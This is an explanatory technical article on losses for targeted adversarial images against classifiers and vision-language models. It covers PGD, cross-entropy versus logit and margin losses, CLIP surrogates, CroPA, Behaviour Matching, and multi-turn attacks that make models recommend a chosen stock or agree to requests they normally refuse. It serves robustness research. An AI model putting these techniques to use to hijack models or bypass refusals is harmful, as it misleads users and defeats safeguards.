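# Targeted losses for adversarial images: cross-entropy toward a chosen output and contrastive similarity on CLIP embeddings

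## Adversarial images, vision-language models and CLIP

An adversarial image is an image altered to make a machine-learning model produce a wrong output, usually through changes too small for a person to notice. The effect is best known in image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. It also occurs in vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and text, such as a question, and generate text in reply.

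*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which succeed when the caption or answer is wrong in any way, from targeted attacks, which succeed only when the output matches a response the attacker chose beforehand. In one of the paper's examples, the clean image shows an armchair in the shape of an avocado and the target is "A hand drawn sketch of a Porsche 911". After the attack, the captioning model BLIP-2 describes the image as a pencil drawing of a small sports car.

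Very few of the possible wrong captions describe a sketched Porsche, so an attacker who wants such a caption needs a way to measure progress toward it. This measure is called a loss, a number computed from the image that falls as the model gets closer to the chosen answer.

### Changing an image within a budget

An attacker with no limits could simply paste in a picture of a Porsche. To rule this out, researchers fix a perturbation budget, written epsilon (ε), which is the largest change they allow to any pixel value. A common choice is 8/255. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets every value move up or down by at most 8: a value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. In symbols, for a clean image $x$ and an adversarial image $x_{\text{adv}}$,

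$$\|x_{\text{adv}} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where the infinity norm on the left picks out the largest single change. It puts no limit on how many pixels change, and attacks typically alter nearly all of them.

Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, describe perturbations at 8/255 as almost imperceptible and those at 0.2 (about 51/255) as obvious. Zhao and colleagues varied the budget on one example and tracked LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. LPIPS rose from 0.013 at a budget of 2 to 0.054 at 8 and 0.158 at 64, while the targeted effect levelled off, so increasing the budget eventually made the damage more visible with little gain in effect. Untargeted attacks, which aim to cause any error, can work with much smaller budgets. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FPT-Noise*, report that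 one with a budget of 1/255 cut CLIP's average classification accuracy over 16 datasets to 0.07%.

The standard way to search inside the budget is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack for robustness work. It repeats three operations:

1. Run the current image through the model, compute the loss, and take its gradient with respect to the pixels. The gradient gives, for every pixel value, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly. Training a network uses the same calculation to adjust the weights; here the weights stay put and the image moves.
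2. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every pixel value by the same small step α in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Clip. Any value that has left the budget goes back to the nearest allowed value, and so does any value below 0 or above 255.

As a formula, with Π for the clipping,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}))\big).$$

Suppose the step size is 2 and the gradient keeps pushing our pixel up from 120. After four steps it reaches 128. The fifth step takes it to 130, and clipping returns it to 128. Mądry and colleagues write the update with a plus sign because their attack is untargeted and increases the loss for the correct label. A targeted attack uses the same procedure with a minus sign, to reduce the loss for the chosen label.

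To test how well PGD searches, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, using small classifiers of handwritten digits and everyday objects. The runs ended at many different images, but their final loss values clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. This led the researchers to conjecture that no other method relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. Their networks were far smaller than a VLM, so applying the result to VLMs is only a working assumption. If it holds, an attacker has little to gain from a better search method and more to gain from a better loss, because PGD will find an image with a low loss whether or not that loss measures what the attacker cares about.

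### From pixels to a written answer

Most VLMs chain together three parts: an image encoder, a connector and a language model. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) credits LLaVA, an open model, with standardising this pipeline. In LLaVA, as Liu, Li and colleagues describe it in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the encoder comes from CLIP and turns the image into a grid of vectors $Z_v$, the image features. The connector is a single matrix $W$ that converts each of these into a vector of the size that the language model uses for words:

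$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v.$$

The language model then receives the converted vectors alongside the vectors for the user's question. Qwen 2.5 VL, a later open model, works the same way. Its image vectors enter the context just like the embedding of any other token (a word or piece of a word), according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

From this context the language model computes one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to one:

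$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The result is the next-token distribution. The system selects a token, appends it to the context and computes the next distribution, and so on until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $L$ tokens is therefore a product,

$$p(y \mid \text{image}, \text{prompt}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(y_i \mid \text{image}, \text{prompt}, y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the answer tokens before position $i$. If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.18. Anyone who holds the weights can compute this number for any answer, including one the model would never write about the clean image, and can follow its gradient back through all three parts to the pixels.

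Newer models keep the same overall design but change details that matter to an attacker. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an image encoder from the SigLIP-2 family (a relative of CLIP), a two-layer connector that merges each 2×2 block of image features into one visual token, and a language model. Liu and colleagues never updated the encoder while training LLaVA, so LLaVA contains the public CLIP encoder unchanged. The Qwen developers first trained only the connector and then trained all three parts together, so their final encoder's weights differ from those of the public encoder they started with. They also send features from three levels of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model, so image information enters the language model at more than one point.

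Some recent models take in images without a separate encoder. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) names Gemma 4 12B Unified and Inkling as large examples. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) finds that an encoder trained from scratch along with the language model performs on par with a pretrained one, but notes that most models still use a pretrained one. Whether a closed VLM uses a pretrained encoder matters because that encoder is the one component an outsider may have, either as an exact copy or as a closely related model.

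### What CLIP computes

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, that Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Each encoder maps its input to a vector, the embedding, in a space that both share. To compare an image with a text, CLIP takes the cosine similarity of their embeddings $u$ and $v$:

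$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Radford and colleagues trained both encoders on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768. The objective is contrastive because, within a batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones. In effect, the encoders learn to identify which of the 32,768 texts in a batch belongs to each image, and which image belongs to each text.

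CLIP divides these similarities by a temperature, a number it learns during training, before a softmax turns them into probabilities. Without this step the probabilities would be almost equal. For example, if two captions have cosine similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 to the same image, a softmax over the raw values gives them about 51% and 49%. Dividing by 0.07, the temperature from which Radford and colleagues started, gives about 67% and 33%. Dividing by 0.01, the lowest temperature they allowed, widens the gap between the logits from 0.05 to 5, and the first caption gets over 99%.

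Gaps of this size are realistic because CLIP's image–text cosine similarities stay well below 1 even for good matches. Using one version of CLIP, Zhao and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.31 between a caption and a picture generated from it, and 0.14 between a caption and an unrelated photograph. Image and text embeddings occupy different regions of the shared space, an offset known as the modality gap.

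CLIP can act as a classifier without further training. The user writes a candidate text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the one with the highest similarity to the image. CLIP cannot generate text, because its text encoder turns a text into a vector and no component does the reverse. Radford and colleagues list as a limitation that CLIP can only choose among the concepts it is given, whereas a captioning model could produce new text. They started with a captioning model, but it learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection, three times more slowly than a simpler system that predicted an unordered bag of words. Switching the simpler system from predicting words to matching images with texts made it another four times more efficient. They therefore gave up the next-token distribution to save computation, so an attacker who works with CLIP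 has no such distribution to use.

The embedding is also a fairly coarse summary. The text encoder accepts at most 76 tokens, so a long target answer does not fit. In a test on surveillance footage, CLIP picked the right description of the scene 91.8% of the time. When Radford and colleagues added a similar but wrong description to the options (such as "parking lot with red car" beside "parking lot with white car"), accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP picked the similar description 40.7% of the time. A loss made from CLIP scores will separate two target answers poorly if CLIP confuses them.

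### Surrogate and victim

PGD needs gradients, and computing them exactly requires the model's weights. An attacker who has the weights and the architecture has white-box access. Anything less is black-box access, which at its most limited means seeing only the text a web service returns. Attackers usually have only black-box access to commercial models.

A common way round the problem is to compute the perturbation on a surrogate, an open model that the attacker can inspect, and then give the resulting image to the victim, the model the attacker wants to mislead. The attack has transferred if it works on a victim that was not used in the optimisation. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) uses a strict form of this setting, in which the attacker never sees the victim's weights, gradients or outputs and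 may not query it. In a looser version, Zhao and colleagues also tried querying the victim repeatedly and estimating a gradient from its outputs.

CLIP is an obvious surrogate because its weights are public and many VLMs use its encoders or their relatives. Cui and colleagues attacked only the image encoders of VLMs, then tested whether each model's description of an image still retrieved one of that image's own captions. At a budget of 8/255, PGD cut LLaVA's score from 36.6% to 13.1% and BLIP-2's from 32.3% to 1.4%. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions that come with explanatory text, accuracy fell by less than 7%. The language model can evidently rely on the question when the image is misleading, at least when the question concerns something the attack did not target.

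These attacks were easier than a targeted attack on a closed model because they were untargeted and ran on the victim's own encoder. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that every method did best against LLaVA when the surrogate was the matching CLIP encoder. When the surrogate was DINOv2-B, an encoder from a quite different family, the most successful method reached an attack success rate of only 19.6%. Mądry and colleagues had earlier found that transfer attacks were also less effective on small classifiers. A network they had hardened against attack kept 64% accuracy under transfer attacks, compared with 46% under white-box PGD.

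An attacker with a VLM's weights can compute the probability of any possible answer, token by token, but a perturbation that raises this probability on one VLM may do nothing to another. An attacker with only CLIP can compute the similarity between whole embeddings, and CLIP's encoder may be close to the victim's, but this similarity doesn't measure how likely the victim is to write one sentence rather than another. Both attackers can run the same PGD within the same 8/255 bound, but each must choose a loss to minimise for a given target answer.

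## Cross-entropy toward a chosen class

The choice of loss is easiest to study in an image classifier, because its possible answers form a fixed list of classes. Here each class, rather than each token, has a logit $z_i$ and a softmax probability $p_i$. If the attacker wants class $t$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The loss is zero when the classifier gives the target a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Differentiating with respect to the logits gives

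$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i,$$

where $y$ is the one-hot target vector, with a 1 for class $t$ and a 0 for every other class. PGD moves against the gradient, so it raises the target's logit with a pull of $1 - p_t$ and lowers each rival's logit in proportion to that rival's current probability. The entries add up to zero, which means that the upward pull on the target equals the total downward push on the rivals.

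Take three classes, with class 2 as the target. The image starts out firmly in class 1 and ends up firmly in class 2:

| Logits | Probabilities | Loss | Gradient in the logits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (4, 0, 0) | (0.965, 0.018, 0.018) | 4.04 | (0.965, −0.982, 0.018) |
| (2, 2, 0) | (0.468, 0.468, 0.063) | 0.76 | (0.468, −0.532, 0.063) |
| (0, 4, 0) | (0.018, 0.965, 0.018) | 0.04 | (0.018, −0.035, 0.018) |

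At the start, nearly all of the push is on class 1 and very little is on class 3. By the last row, the pull on the target has dropped from 0.98 to 0.035, a factor of about 28. An attacker who only wants to fool this classifier could stop there, but one who wants the image to transfer may prefer to keep going, since another network will have different class boundaries.

### Losses that do not fade

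Li, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*, argued that the fading gradient is one reason targeted attacks transfer badly. Many transfer attacks use momentum, which means they step along a running total of past gradients to steady the direction. If new gradients keep shrinking, the old ones dominate the total and the image keeps moving in an outdated direction, which the researchers named noise curing. They also argued that cross-entropy does too little to move the image away from its original class.

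Their replacement has two terms. The first measures the distance from the normalised logits to the target vector in a Poincaré ball, a curved space in which distances grow without limit toward the edge. The target vector lies almost exactly on the edge, so the gradient grows as the attack approaches it. The second is a triplet loss, which compares the distance to the target label with the distance to the true label. Because both labels are one-hot vectors, it simplifies to

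$$\left[\frac{|z_{\text{true}}| - |z_t|}{\|z\|_2} + \gamma\right]_+,$$

where $\gamma$ is a small constant and the bracket with a plus sign means that negative values count as zero. For positive logits this is the original class's lead over the target, scaled by the length of the logit vector. Li and colleagues computed perturbations on five networks together and tested them on a sixth, with a budget of 16/255 and 20 iterations. Average targeted success rose from 29.1% with cross-entropy to 35.9% with the Poincaré term and 38.0% with both.

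An older alternative comes from white-box work. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wanted the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen class, and compared seven losses for finding it. The best was a margin loss on the logits,

$$\max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big),$$

which measures how far the strongest rival is ahead of the target. The constant $\kappa$ sets the lead at which the target is far enough in front and the loss stops falling. Until then the pull on the target logit is exactly 1. On handwritten digits with randomly chosen targets, the margin loss needed an average perturbation of length 3.47 and cross-entropy one of 4.35, and both always succeeded. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) likewise attacks with logit differences, because they reduced a network's accuracy further than cross-entropy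 did. Neither result concerns transfer.

The simplest option is the logit loss, $L = -z_t$, which uses only the target logit. At every step, its gradient is −1 with respect to the target logit and 0 with respect to every other logit.

### The 2020 comparison

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, ran the comparison that made the logit loss popular. They used 1,000 images, each with an assigned target from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Their four classifiers had quite different architectures: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception-v3. Every attack used momentum and two standard methods for improving transfer, smoothing the gradient and randomly resizing and padding the image at each step. Earlier studies had typically stopped at 20 iterations or fewer. This study ran up to 300, and most of the logit loss's advantage appeared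 after the point where the others had stopped.

| Test (targeted success, %) | Cross-entropy | Poincaré + triplet | Logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, 20 iterations | 26.9 | 26.7 | 29.3 |
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, 300 iterations | 42.6 | 54.7 | 72.5 |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16, 300 iterations | 30.4 | 34.4 | 62.7 |
| ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, 300 iterations | 4.1 | 5.9 | 9.4 |
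| Several surrogates, some similar to the victim, 20 iterations | 51.6 | 56.8 | 57.8 |
| Several surrogates, some similar to the victim, 100 iterations | 87.7 | 84.4 | 88.1 |
| Target ranked 2nd on the clean image | 89.9 | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| Target ranked last on the clean image | 25.1 | 38.2 | 52.8 |
| Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service | 7 | 8 | 18 |

The logit loss was well ahead in the harder tests, but the choice of loss mattered much less in the easier ones. With several surrogates, some with architectures similar to the victim's, cross-entropy nearly matched the logit loss at 100 iterations. The Poincaré and triplet losses led cross-entropy at 20 iterations in this setting but trailed it at 100. Cross-entropy performed best when the target was already the classifier's second guess. In a test of 100 images on Google's service, cross-entropy and the logit loss removed the correct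 label equally often (51%) and differed only in how often they reached the target.

Zhao, Liu and Larson explained the result by the fading gradient: cross-entropy runs out of pull, while the logit loss can go on improving.

### Size and direction

That explanation runs into a difficulty with PGD's sign step, under which gradients of (0.3, −0.2) and (0.003, −0.002) move the pixels by exactly the same amounts. To find out what remains of cross-entropy after this, write $\nabla z_i$ for the gradient of logit $i$ with respect to the pixels and separate size from direction:

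$$\nabla_x L = -(1 - p_t)\Big(\nabla z_t - \sum_{i \ne t} w_i \nabla z_i\Big), \qquad w_i = \frac{p_i}{1 - p_t}.$$

The factor $1 - p_t$ shrinks as $p_t$ approaches 1, but it is always positive, so it does not affect the sign step. The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and set how much of each rival's gradient is subtracted from $\nabla z_t$. The logit loss steps along $\nabla z_t$ alone, and the margin loss steps along $\nabla z_t$ minus the gradient of the strongest rival. For a single model without momentum, the three losses therefore differ only in what they subtract from $\nabla z_t$, until the margin loss reaches $\kappa$ and stops. With two classes, cross-entropy and the margin loss take identical steps up to that point.

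Adding momentum need not change this. In Zhao, Liu and Larson's published formula, the attack divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute entries before adding it to the running total, which also cancels $1 - p_t$. If their single-model runs followed the formula, fading cannot explain why cross-entropy reached only 42.6% on DenseNet-121 while the logit loss reached 72.5%. Their appendix gives further evidence against fading as the explanation. The logit loss far outperformed the margin loss at every setting of $\kappa$ they tried, even though the margin loss's gradient in the logits doesn't fade before $\kappa$. They explained this result by suggesting that suppressing other classes, which cross-entropy also does, can get in the way of raising the target.

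It is less clear why suppressing rivals should hurt transfer. Late in an attack, the strongest rivals are probably classes that resemble the target, such as similar breeds when the target is a breed of dog. Subtracting their gradients would cancel the features the breeds share and leave the details that this surrogate uses to tell them apart, which another network may not use. This is a conjecture, and none of these experiments isolates the effect, but some observations fit it. When Zhao, Liu and Larson removed the budget and started from noise, the images showed recognisable traits of the target, and they inferred that targeted transfer relies on features many networks learn. The better results for cross-entropy on second-ranked targets also fit, since only one class ranks above the target and lowering its score helps.

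In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) attacked ResNet-50 and tracked the average lead of the target's logit over those of its 20 strongest rivals. Under cross-entropy, the lead rose quickly and levelled off at a value they estimated at around 10, and then the logits of target and rivals fell together. Under the logit loss, the lead kept growing, although the rivals' logits also rose considerably. Weng and colleagues then modified cross-entropy by dividing all logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax. Against a single rival, a lead of 10 gives the target a probability of 0.99995; setting $T = 5$ reduces the lead to 2 and the probability to 0.88. With this change, the lead kept growing under cross-entropy too, and at $T = 20$ it grew much as it did under the logit loss. In their ImageNet tests, attacks using the modified losses transferred better than previous methods.

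So cross-entropy can push down rivals and still transfer well. But raising the temperature changes the gradient's direction as well as its size, because it evens out the weights $w_i$ and spreads the push across more rivals. For three rivals with logits of 6, 3 and 0, the weights are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002 at $T = 1$, and 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16 at $T = 5$. An improvement from raising the temperature could therefore come from larger gradients late in the attack or from no longer concentrating on the strongest rival.

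Weng and colleagues also tried dividing the logits by the current gap between the two highest, which keeps the target's probability below 0.731 once the target leads. Another variant drops cross-entropy and maximises the cosine between the image's final feature vector and the classifier's weight vector for the target class. This has the form of a similarity loss that matches the image's features to the class weights.

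No single replacement has become standard. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024), a follow-up by the same group, notes that the best of these adjustments must be chosen separately for each surrogate, and proposes a Gaussian-based one that also outperforms the logit loss. *On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) proposes a "balanced logit loss" and tests it on low-ranked targets and defended models as well. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, still describes cross-entropy as widely adopted. White-box testers often use both kinds of loss. AutoAttack, a well-known set of robustness tests described in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022), includes one attack with cross-entropy and another with a ratio of logit differences,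 on the grounds that diverse attacks make a test more reliable.

### When the size of the gradient counts

The complaint about fading holds for some attacks, such as those that use momentum without the division. Li and colleagues left the division out because it gives every iteration the same influence, however weak its gradient. Suppose an attack adds up raw gradients without discounting old ones, and the first ten each have size 0.98 in the same direction. Their total is 9.8. If later gradients have size 0.035 in the opposite direction, the attack needs 280 of them to cancel the first ten. Under these conditions, cross-entropy can get stuck in an early direction, and a loss with steadier gradients should help.

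Gradient size also matters when an attacker adds up losses from several surrogates. If one surrogate gives the target a probability of 0.965 and another gives it 0.018, the cross-entropy gradient on the target logit is about 28 times as large for the second. The logit loss gives both the same gradient. Cross-entropy's uneven weighting may help, since a perturbation that already works on one surrogate has more to gain from the other. Li and colleagues avoided the issue by averaging the logits of all surrogates and computing one loss from the average, so that the same factor applies to every model.

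The same problem arises with one model when the loss is a sum of different terms. Carlini and Wagner minimised a loss plus the length of the perturbation, weighted by a constant, and found that no single constant works well throughout the optimisation if the size of the loss's gradient changes greatly. The logit loss has its own weakness in such sums. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) adds a term that rewards cosine similarity between features, and reports that this helps less when the main loss is the logit loss. The paper's explanation is that the logit loss can grow indefinitely while cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so the similarity term loses influence.

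Finally, rounding can reduce the gradient to zero. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on probabilities or cross-entropy instead of logits, and its success rate fell to 88.62% on a network trained without explicit regularisation. The attack failed on images whose cross-entropy loss was exactly zero, which left no meaningful gradient. A sign step can magnify a tiny gradient but not a zero one. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the target's probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit exceeds a single rival's by about 17. Weng and colleagues observed a plateau at a lead of only about 10, so rounding is unlikely to have held cross-entropy back in their runs.

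## Cross-entropy toward a chosen sentence

A VLM picks every token from its whole vocabulary, so at each step it works as a classifier whose classes are tokens. To steer it toward a target answer $y$ of $L$ tokens, an attacker adds up one cross-entropy term per token:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{\text{adv}}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(y_i \mid x_{\text{adv}}, \text{prompt}, y_{<i}).$$

This sum is minus the log of the probability of the whole answer. For the three-token answer with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the terms are 0.693, 0.916 and 0.105, which add up to about 1.71, or −log 0.18. *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2026) uses the sum of logs because the product of the probabilities is numerically unstable. A hundred tokens at 0.1 each have a joint probability of $10^{-100}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, while their losses add up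 to about 230. Researchers often divide the sum by $L$ and report a mean loss per token.

At each position, the gradient with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot target, just as for a single class. PGD's sign step cancels the factor $1 - p_t$ for a single class but not for a sentence, because the gradients from all positions are added together at each pixel and the factors determine their relative weights. The shrinking gradient that may hurt cross-entropy on classifiers therefore probably helps here, since it reduces the weight on tokens that are already likely and keeps it on those that are still unlikely.

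### The target's own words as context

To compute the term for the fifth token, the attacker places the first four tokens of the target in the context, regardless of what the model would have written. This is called teacher forcing, and the product formula for the probability of an answer requires it. If the model wrote its own opening, such as "The picture shows", the target's fifth token would no longer make sense as the next token. Teacher forcing also lets a single pass through the model produce the distributions at all positions, and no gradient has to pass through the discrete step of selecting a token.

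The loss therefore measures only the probability of one exact wording. When Zhao and colleagues aimed for a hand-drawn sketch of a Porsche, BLIP-2 described a pencil drawing of a sports car. A person would call that close, but cross-entropy does not reward the similarity. Because softmax probabilities sum to one, a higher probability for "pencil" leaves less for "hand".

The loss also depends on how the sentence is split into tokens. One model's tokenizer may keep "Porsche" as one token while another splits it into two, so an attacker who wants the same sentence from both models has to compute a separate sum for each. To get the sentence and nothing after it, the attacker must include the end-of-answer marker in the target tokens. Every probability in the sum also depends on the prompt, and the attacker usually doesn't know what the user will ask.

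### Low loss and the wrong sentence

In greedy decoding, the system always selects the most probable token. Whether it then produces the target depends on the target's rank at each position, which the loss doesn't measure. Two ten-token sentences show the difference:

| Probabilities of the target tokens | Mean loss | Probability of the sentence | Result of greedy decoding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
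| All ten at 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.6% | The target sentence |
| The first at 0.3, behind a rival at 0.5; the other nine at 0.99 | 0.13 | 27% | A different sentence from the first token on |

In the first row, no rival token can have a probability above 0.4, so the model selects the target token at every step. In the second row, the model selects a rival at the first step. The nine values of 0.99 apply only after the target's first token, which the model never selects, so they don't show how the answer continues after the rival. If the system instead samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the second sentence is about 45 times as likely to appear as the first.

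*Sleeping Secrets* (2026), a study of private data leaking from language models, proves in general that greedy decoding reproduces the target if each target token is strictly more probable than every rival, given the true tokens before it. The proof is by induction. The first token is chosen correctly, so the second is chosen in the context the condition assumes, and the same holds for each later token. A falling loss does not guarantee this condition. In the paper's example, a target token's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.41 while a rival's rises from 0.35 to 0.45, so the loss improves but the answer changes from right to wrong.

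A total loss below log 2 (about 0.69), summed over all tokens, guarantees that greedy decoding produces the target sentence. The sentence then has a probability above one half, so each of its tokens does too, and no other token can be more likely at any position. For ten tokens, this means a mean loss below 0.069, which is far stricter than greedy decoding needs, so a tester does better to decode the answer and check it. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023), which perturbs a language model's activations instead of an image, minimises the mean cross-entropy but counts a success only when the target is the model's greedy continuation.

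### One prompt or many

In *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how much an attack depends on its prompt. They used short targets such as "unknown" and counted an attempt as successful only if the output matched the target exactly. Most of their tests ran on OpenFlamingo-9B, an open VLM, with a budget of 16/255. The test prompts were general questions, questions about the particular image, and requests to classify or caption it.

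An image optimised for a single prompt produced "unknown" in only 22% of tests. Minimising the sum of the losses over ten prompts raised the rate to 62%. Most of the gain came between one prompt and five, and adding more than ten helped only marginally.

Luo and colleagues then proposed the Cross-Prompt Attack (CroPA), which makes the prompts harder as the attack proceeds. It adds a perturbation $\delta_t$ to the embeddings of the prompt's tokens as well as a perturbation $\delta_v$ to the image, and gives the two opposite aims:

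$$\min_{\delta_v} \max_{\delta_t} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta_v,\; \text{prompt} + \delta_t).$$

At each iteration the algorithm draws a prompt from the set and adjusts the image to lower the loss. Every few iterations it also adjusts the prompt's embeddings to raise the loss, so the image has to work even with the most resistant nearby version of each prompt. At test time the attacker discards the altered prompts and uses only the image.

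Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting CroPA*, repeated the experiment with the original code and obtained similar overall figures:

| Exact matches with "unknown" | One prompt | Ten prompts | CroPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General questions | 24% | 67% | 92% |
| Questions about the image | 39% | 86% | 98% |
| Classification | 21% | 64% | 70% |
| Captioning | 5% | 31% | 34% |
| All four | 22% | 62% | 74% |
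| All four, 2025 reproduction | 29% | 61% | 77% |

Luo and colleagues decoded the altered embeddings back into text to explain why CroPA works better than using a longer list of prompts. Each embedding was still closest to its original token, so the altered prompts lay between readable ones, at points that no ordinary prompt could reach.

Nobody has explained why some targets are harder than others. With CroPA, "metaphor" succeeded in 87% of tests and "not sure" in 55%, although "not sure" is a much more natural answer to a question about an image. Luo and colleagues concluded from six targets that meaning, length and word frequency do not explain the differences. Mittal and colleagues suggested that abstract targets do badly in captioning because they have little visual content. Their own results fit this poorly, because "metaphor" is hardly a visual word but reached 58% in captioning, compared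 with 0.1% for "not sure".

CroPA also weakens when context other than the prompt changes, though the size of the drop differed between two experiments. OpenFlamingo accepts example images along with the question. When Mittal and colleagues added two that had not been present during optimisation, CroPA's captioning success for "unknown" fell from 42% to 3%. In the original experiment, the same change reduced it only from 34% to 26%.

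Mittal and colleagues raised CroPA's success rate in some tests by giving it a better starting point. Before running CroPA, they generated a picture illustrating the target text and moved the attacked image's encoder features toward that picture's. On BLIP-2, the overall success rate rose from 82% to 88% for "very good" and from 85% to 93% for "too late". The BLIP-2 baselines listed for "unknown" and "I am sorry" are identical to the OpenFlamingo figures, so those comparisons are best left aside.

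### Behaviour Matching

Bigger prompt sets can go well beyond CroPA's results. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Image Hijacks*, introduced Behaviour Matching, which treats the attacker's goal as a function $B$ from contexts to outputs. For each context $c$ in a large set $C$, the function gives the output the attacker wants, and the attack minimises the teacher-forced cross-entropy summed over all of them:

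$$\min_{x_{\text{adv}}} \sum_{c \in C} \mathrm{CE}\big(M(x_{\text{adv}}, c, B(c)),\; B(c)\big).$$

Here $M$ returns the model's predictions at each position of the target output when that output is fed in. In the simplest case, $B$ gives the same sentence for every context. Bailey and colleagues chose a sentence that sends the user to a website and trained images against a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, using contexts from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 written instructions. They then rounded the pixels to whole numbers and tested the images on 1,000 held-out instructions, requiring the model's output to match the chosen sentence exactly, apart from spaces at either end.

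The image produced the sentence 99% of the time at a budget of 8/255, 94% of the time at 4/255, and never at 2/255. The attack succeeds only if every token in the sentence ranks first, so a slightly weaker perturbation may fail completely even if most of the sentence is already likely.

This result seems to conflict with Luo and colleagues' finding that prompts beyond the tenth add little, but the experiments differ. Luo and colleagues attacked a different model and tracked runs of up to 1,900 iterations, while Bailey and colleagues trained for as long as 12 hours on a data-centre GPU. Alpaca's instructions are also text-only requests from a single collection, so the test contexts resembled the training ones, and none specifically tested captioning, where CroPA was weakest. The 99% result shows that one image can fix the answer to a great many requests, but not that it would do so for every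 kind of request. When Bailey and colleagues tried such images on a VLM they had left out of training, the sentence never appeared.

The function $B$ can also give a different output for each context. In another experiment, the target was a fixed template with the user's message copied into it. The attack succeeded in 73% of tests at 8/255 and 96% at 32/255. Bailey and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the model having to reproduce the template character for character and also fill it in correctly.

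For comparison, short strings of text were also optimised for the fixed-sentence target, and they gave an exact match only 13.5% of the time. Most of the failed answers contained the target followed by extra tokens, so a test that allowed extra tokens would have given a much higher success rate.

In a further experiment, Bailey and colleagues trained images to make LLaVA begin its reply with words of agreement to requests it would normally refuse. The loss covered only those opening words, and the researchers judged by hand whether the full reply complied. Success was 92% when pixel changes were limited to 8/255 or 16/255 but fell to 64% with no limit, even though removing the limit can in principle only help the loss. The researchers suspect that, with more freedom, the image fitted the opening words so closely that the model wrote them and then failed to answer.

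### Later turns of a conversation

An image usually stays in a VLM's context for a whole conversation, so a question may come after many earlier exchanges. Schlarmann and Hein tested this on three recent open models at 8/255. They optimised images to make the model give a fixed recommendation, such as a certain stock, when asked about that topic. On Qwen3-VL, an image optimised for the single question and answer failed almost completely once any other exchange came first. It also made the recommendation appear in answers to unrelated questions. Both failures can occur at a very low loss, because cross-entropy for one prompt does not constrain the model's replies to other prompts.

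Their remedy is to write the missing requirements into the objective. The attack maximises the sum of two log-probabilities:

$$\log p(\text{normal answer} \mid \text{first prompt}) + \log p(\text{target} \mid \text{conversation},\, \text{trigger question}).$$

The first term preserves the model's normal reply to an ordinary opening request. For the second, the algorithm varies the conversation length, up to eight turns, so that the image does not depend on one history. During optimisation, the earlier replies are those the model gave to the clean image. At test time, the model replies to the altered image instead, and the target still appeared in some conversations of more than 25 turns and 10,000 tokens. Rewording the questions reduced success only slightly.

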